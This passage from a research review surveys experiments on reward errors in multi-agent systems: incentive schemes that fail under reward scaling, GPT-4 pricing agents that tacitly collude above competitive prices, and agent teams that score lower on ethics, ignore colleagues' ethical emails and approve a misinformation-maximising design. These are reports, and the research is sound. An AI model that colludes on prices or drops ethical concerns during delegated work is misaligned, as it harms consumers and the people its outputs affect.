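Unlike a plain entropy bonus, the penalty can help agents coordinate when they share a starting model. Suppose both clinics' agents start from a model that chooses supplier A 90% of the time. With α = 1 and λ = 1, the only equilibrium has each agent choosing A about 96% of the time, so they choose the same supplier in 92% of cases, compared with 50% under the entropy bonus. But the starting model can also lead them to coordinate on the worse supplier. If α is 1.5, B is the better choice, yet the agents still choose A about 96% of the time. This equilibrium is unique and hardly responds to small reward errors, but each clinic gets about 0.92 when it could get 1.5.

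## Experiments with trained agents and language models

A direct test of the theory would add an error of known size to agents' true rewards, train the agents on the altered rewards, and measure their welfare under the true ones. Very few published experiments do this, even in 2025 and 2026. The experiments in earlier sections instead computed welfare in random delegation games, varied the data that agents learned from, or changed the agents' partners in the stag hunt and Overcooked. Most of the remaining evidence is also indirect, because the researchers changed something other than the rewards.

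### Incentives that fail when rewards change scale

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It studies agents that reward one another for cooperating, and it changes the scale of their other rewards during training.

Their basic example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets R = −1 if both cooperate and P = −2 if both defect. An agent that defects alone gets T = 0 and leaves the other with S = −3. In an existing method called MATE, the agents also exchange tokens of fixed value x. Two cooperators gain 2x each. If only one agent cooperates, it gains x and the defector loses x. Cooperating is then the best choice whatever the other agent does if

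R + 2x ≥ T − x, for when the other cooperates, and

S + x ≥ P, for when the other defects.

Together these give the threshold

x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3},

which is 1 here, exactly the value that MATE normally uses.

Multiplying all four payoffs by a factor c doesn't change the dilemma, but it multiplies the threshold by c. With x = 1, a factor of 1.01 is enough to make mutual defection a strict equilibrium of a single round, even though no payoff changes by more than 0.03. Mutual cooperation also remains an equilibrium until c exceeds 3, after which mutual defection is the only one.

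Altmann and colleagues trained agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in games where two or four agents collect coins, and in a game where 12 agents harvest apples that grow back more slowly as fewer remain. They ran each method 20 times per setting. Depending on the condition, the rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, started at ten times and rose in steps, or oscillated and sometimes came close to zero. MATE agents became much less cooperative in every case except the apple game with steadily growing rewards. Agents that learned how much reward to give each other, using a method called LIO, maintained their level of cooperation only in the four-agent coin game.

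The threshold explains why agents fail when rewards grow, but not why they fail when rewards shrink, since a token worth 1 is then more than large enough. Altmann and colleagues suggest that fixed incentives can become too strong relative to the other rewards. But the formula sets no upper limit on the token's value, so the cause probably lies in how the agents learn.

The paper's own method, DRIVE, has agents exchange the differences between their rewards instead of fixed tokens. If one agent keeps exploiting another, the exchange swaps their payoffs, so the exploiter gets S and the other agent gets T. This makes cooperating the better choice at any reward scale. DRIVE agents kept cooperating in all four conditions, apart from brief dips when the rewards were almost zero. However, the method depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly.

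These changes differ from typical reward model errors because they scaled every agent's rewards by the same factor, often a large one. Agents without any tokens were unaffected because their training normalized the rewards. The damage came from a mismatch between two parts of the reward. Developers could create the same mismatch by combining a learned reward with a fixed penalty and then retraining the reward model on a different scale.

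### Agents that care about each other's rewards

Researchers can also change rewards by a known amount by having agents share them. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) trained agents that gave part of their reward to the others. If each of seven agents keeps a seventh of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, all seven receive the same reward, which removes all externalities. In one task, agents that shared this way still earned less in total than a single trained agent could earn alone, because they had trouble coordinating. In another, sharing allowed one agent to clean full-time while the others harvested apples. In a third, sharing slightly reduced welfare.

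In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), Bowen Baker had earlier trained agents whose rewards were random mixtures of all the agents' rewards, giving them only noisy information about the mixtures. The agents learned to return cooperation, take reputations into account and form teams. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where selfish training usually ends in mutual defection, this training raised welfare. The result fits the theory of Kreps and colleagues that doubt about a partner's reward can make cooperation worthwhile. But Baker's agents trained with large, varied changes to their rewards and could learn to expect them, whereas an agent with a faulty reward model usually has no warning of the error.

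### How instructions change prices

Developers often give language model agents their goals in words, so a small change in wording is a natural substitute for a small change in reward. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests such changes in a simulated market where two companies sell similar products. In each of 300 periods, each company's GPT-4 agent set a price using past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. The agents could communicate only through prices. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both companies charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92.

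The researchers compared two sets of instructions, both of which told the agent to maximize long-run profit and explore different strategies. The "profit" version also warned against actions that undermine profitability. The "sales" version encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each version, prices were typically above the competitive level. They averaged 1.69 with the sales version and were substantially higher with the profit version, sometimes above the monopoly price.

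Agents with the profit version had the information about undercutting. When the researchers asked whether a lower price typically leads to more sales, the agents answered yes all 20 times.

Changing the stated goal had less effect. The researchers rewrote the sales version to say that earlier profits are better than later ones. A rational agent with this goal should give less weight to future retaliation and be more willing to cut prices, but the average over 12 runs was still 1.69. The agents' plans even mentioned price wars more often. Since a change of goal can matter less than a change of emphasis, it is hard to say how large a reward error a given change in wording represents.

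The effect also depended on the other agent's instructions. When the two companies used different versions, the agent with the sales version charged less and earned more than its rival. The agent with the profit version charged less than it did when its rival also had the profit version.

Fish and colleagues think the agents set high prices partly to avoid price wars. They reset completed simulations to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and found that the agent then set higher prices. The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price changes, so one price cut was likely to lead to another. In a repeated market, the threat of retaliation can sustain high prices in equilibrium even if every agent's reward is correct. The wording may therefore have affected which equilibrium the agents reached rather than what they tried to maximize.

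Later tests found similar behavior. When the researchers ran the profit version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79 over 21 runs. In an earlier experiment with auctions, agents made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions emphasized the benefits of low bids, and 0.6% when the instructions emphasized winning.

### A hidden penalty on high prices

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit version again led to higher prices, but the effect was weaker. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit version and 29% with the sales version. Garra then tried three ways of lowering prices, with seven runs for each combination of instructions and intervention.

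| Intervention | Average price, profit version | Average price, sales version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The third seller had the largest effect, but it also changed the market itself and lowered the competitive price to about 1.38.

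The penalty is the closest of these interventions to a reward error, because it reduced the profits that the agents saw without telling them why. With the profit version, it removed most of the excess over the competitive price, although it took only 4.7% of profit on average in the last 50 periods. But the penalty rose with the price and built up over time, so agents that kept charging high prices would have paid far more. A 5% error in the reward would therefore not necessarily have the same effect.

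### Small games with altered payoffs

Simple games give researchers more control over the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by ten factors spanning five orders of magnitude. Rational agents would ignore the change, but the language models' cooperation shifted with the scale, in ways that depended on the language of the prompt. The externalities were also large, since an agent's payoff was almost unrelated to its own cooperation (a correlation of −0.015) and closely related to its partner's (0.916).

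Language models can also behave differently when the wording of a game changes but the payoffs don't. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compared versions of four games that described the same payoffs either as a business decision or as sharing between friends. Across three models, the friendly version raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points. This estimate is based on rates reconstructed from earlier publications, so it's less certain than one from a new experiment. Still, an effect this large could easily hide the effect of a small payoff error, so a good test would have to keep the wording fixed or average over many wordings.

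The design of *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) could separate an agent's response to its own rewards from its response to another agent's. It uses matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Raising the first player's prize for one of the matches should change only the second player's equilibrium strategy, for the same reason that the buyer's faulty reward model changed the supplier's behavior in the earlier example. The game comes from experiments with people that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001. When they made one prize four times as large, the share of first players choosing the option with that prize rose from 48% to 96%, although the equilibrium share stayed at 50%. If language models behave the same way, equilibrium theory will mispredict which agent reacts to a reward error.

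Some models may not calculate an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that an untrained base model recalled standard answers from the names of games. Models that the researchers trained on fresh payoff tables succeeded in 83% of games with three actions per player, even when padding made the prompts as long as those for games with 12 actions. In real 12-action games, they succeeded in only 7%. For agents that fail this often, reward errors may matter less than reasoning errors.

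The same paper proves that a strategy's exploitability, the amount a player could gain by deviating from it, changes smoothly with the payoffs. However, the equilibrium that a standard solver picks can change abruptly when the payoffs change slightly. Training a model to copy the solver's answers may therefore give it very different targets for almost identical games, while training it to reduce exploitability provides a more stable signal.

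### Teams that lose sight of the whole task

Researchers have also compared groups of agents with single agents without changing the rewards. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to teams of language model agents and to single agents using the same model. In ten tasks, the agents wrote business proposals, such as how to increase a bank's profits, for situations based on US enforcement actions. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to choose which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Each task set a business goal against an ethical concern. In the news task, for example, misinformation attracted more views.

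Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals scored 0.55 higher for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics, measured by how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for its models. In the software tasks, the teams' ethics scores were about 0.15 lower. Single agents refused more often, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap in the proposals. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals also found those from single agents more ethical (0.72 versus 0.38).

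Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to task decomposition. An agent that only has to produce financial projections doesn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal, and a concern can disappear if nobody writes it into the smaller tasks. They also found coordination failures. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and stopped writing to those agents. In one software run, an agent that had built a balanced way of ranking articles approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation. All the agents in a team had the same overall goal, so these failures don't require conflicting rewards.

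The gap also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank to 0.045 for the proposals and 0.007 for the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 for the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that teams fail because of rewards: agents follow generic goals from their training instead of the goals of their assigned roles. They trained a small model to comment on the agents' work, and its comments raised a Claude 3.7 Sonnet team's score on a data analysis test from 10.5% to 35.6%. But this doesn't show that rewards caused the failures, because they didn't vary the agents' rewards and good feedback could help regardless of the cause.

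### Draining a shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a language model manage electricity for four users who share a reserve. Each agent is instructed to keep its own user supplied for as long as possible. It can store energy, contribute to the reserve, draw from it or switch off some of its user's demand. The agents can't communicate or see what the others have drawn, but they are told that heavy use can reduce future capacity for everyone.

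The reserve renews fastest when it's half full. Together, the users need 11 kWh from it per round. The researchers kept this demand fixed and varied only the renewal rate. The table shows the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level, over ten runs of 24 rounds each.

| Fastest possible renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
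| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The threshold at 11 kWh is a fold like the one in the game about record-keeping effort. If the agents always draw 11 kWh and contribute nothing, and the fastest renewal is above 11 kWh, there are two reserve levels at which renewal equals what they take. These levels meet at half capacity when the fastest renewal equals 11 kWh and vanish when it's lower. An empty reserve doesn't renew itself, so faster renewal alone wouldn't bring it back. In the condition with the slowest renewal, 29 of the 30 runs ended with an almost empty reserve, and the users had to get most of their backup energy from the grid in the second half of the run.

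The agents could have avoided depleting the reserve by switching off some demand or contributing more. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated an approximate equilibrium for self-interested users who discount later rounds. With a discount factor of 0.95, these users preserve the reserve in every condition, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. With a factor of 0.90, the shortfall in the slowest condition is 0.582, close to Grok's result, and it falls to 0 by a factor of 0.94. In this calculation, a fairly small error in how much agents value the future can deplete the reserve, but nobody varied that value for the language models.

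The researchers say that limited planning, a poor understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same pattern. When they let the models reason for longer in the slowest condition, Gemini's shortfall fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while the other two models didn't improve. Limited reasoning was therefore probably a large part of Gemini's problem, but the extra reasoning could have improved its planning, its understanding of renewal or both.
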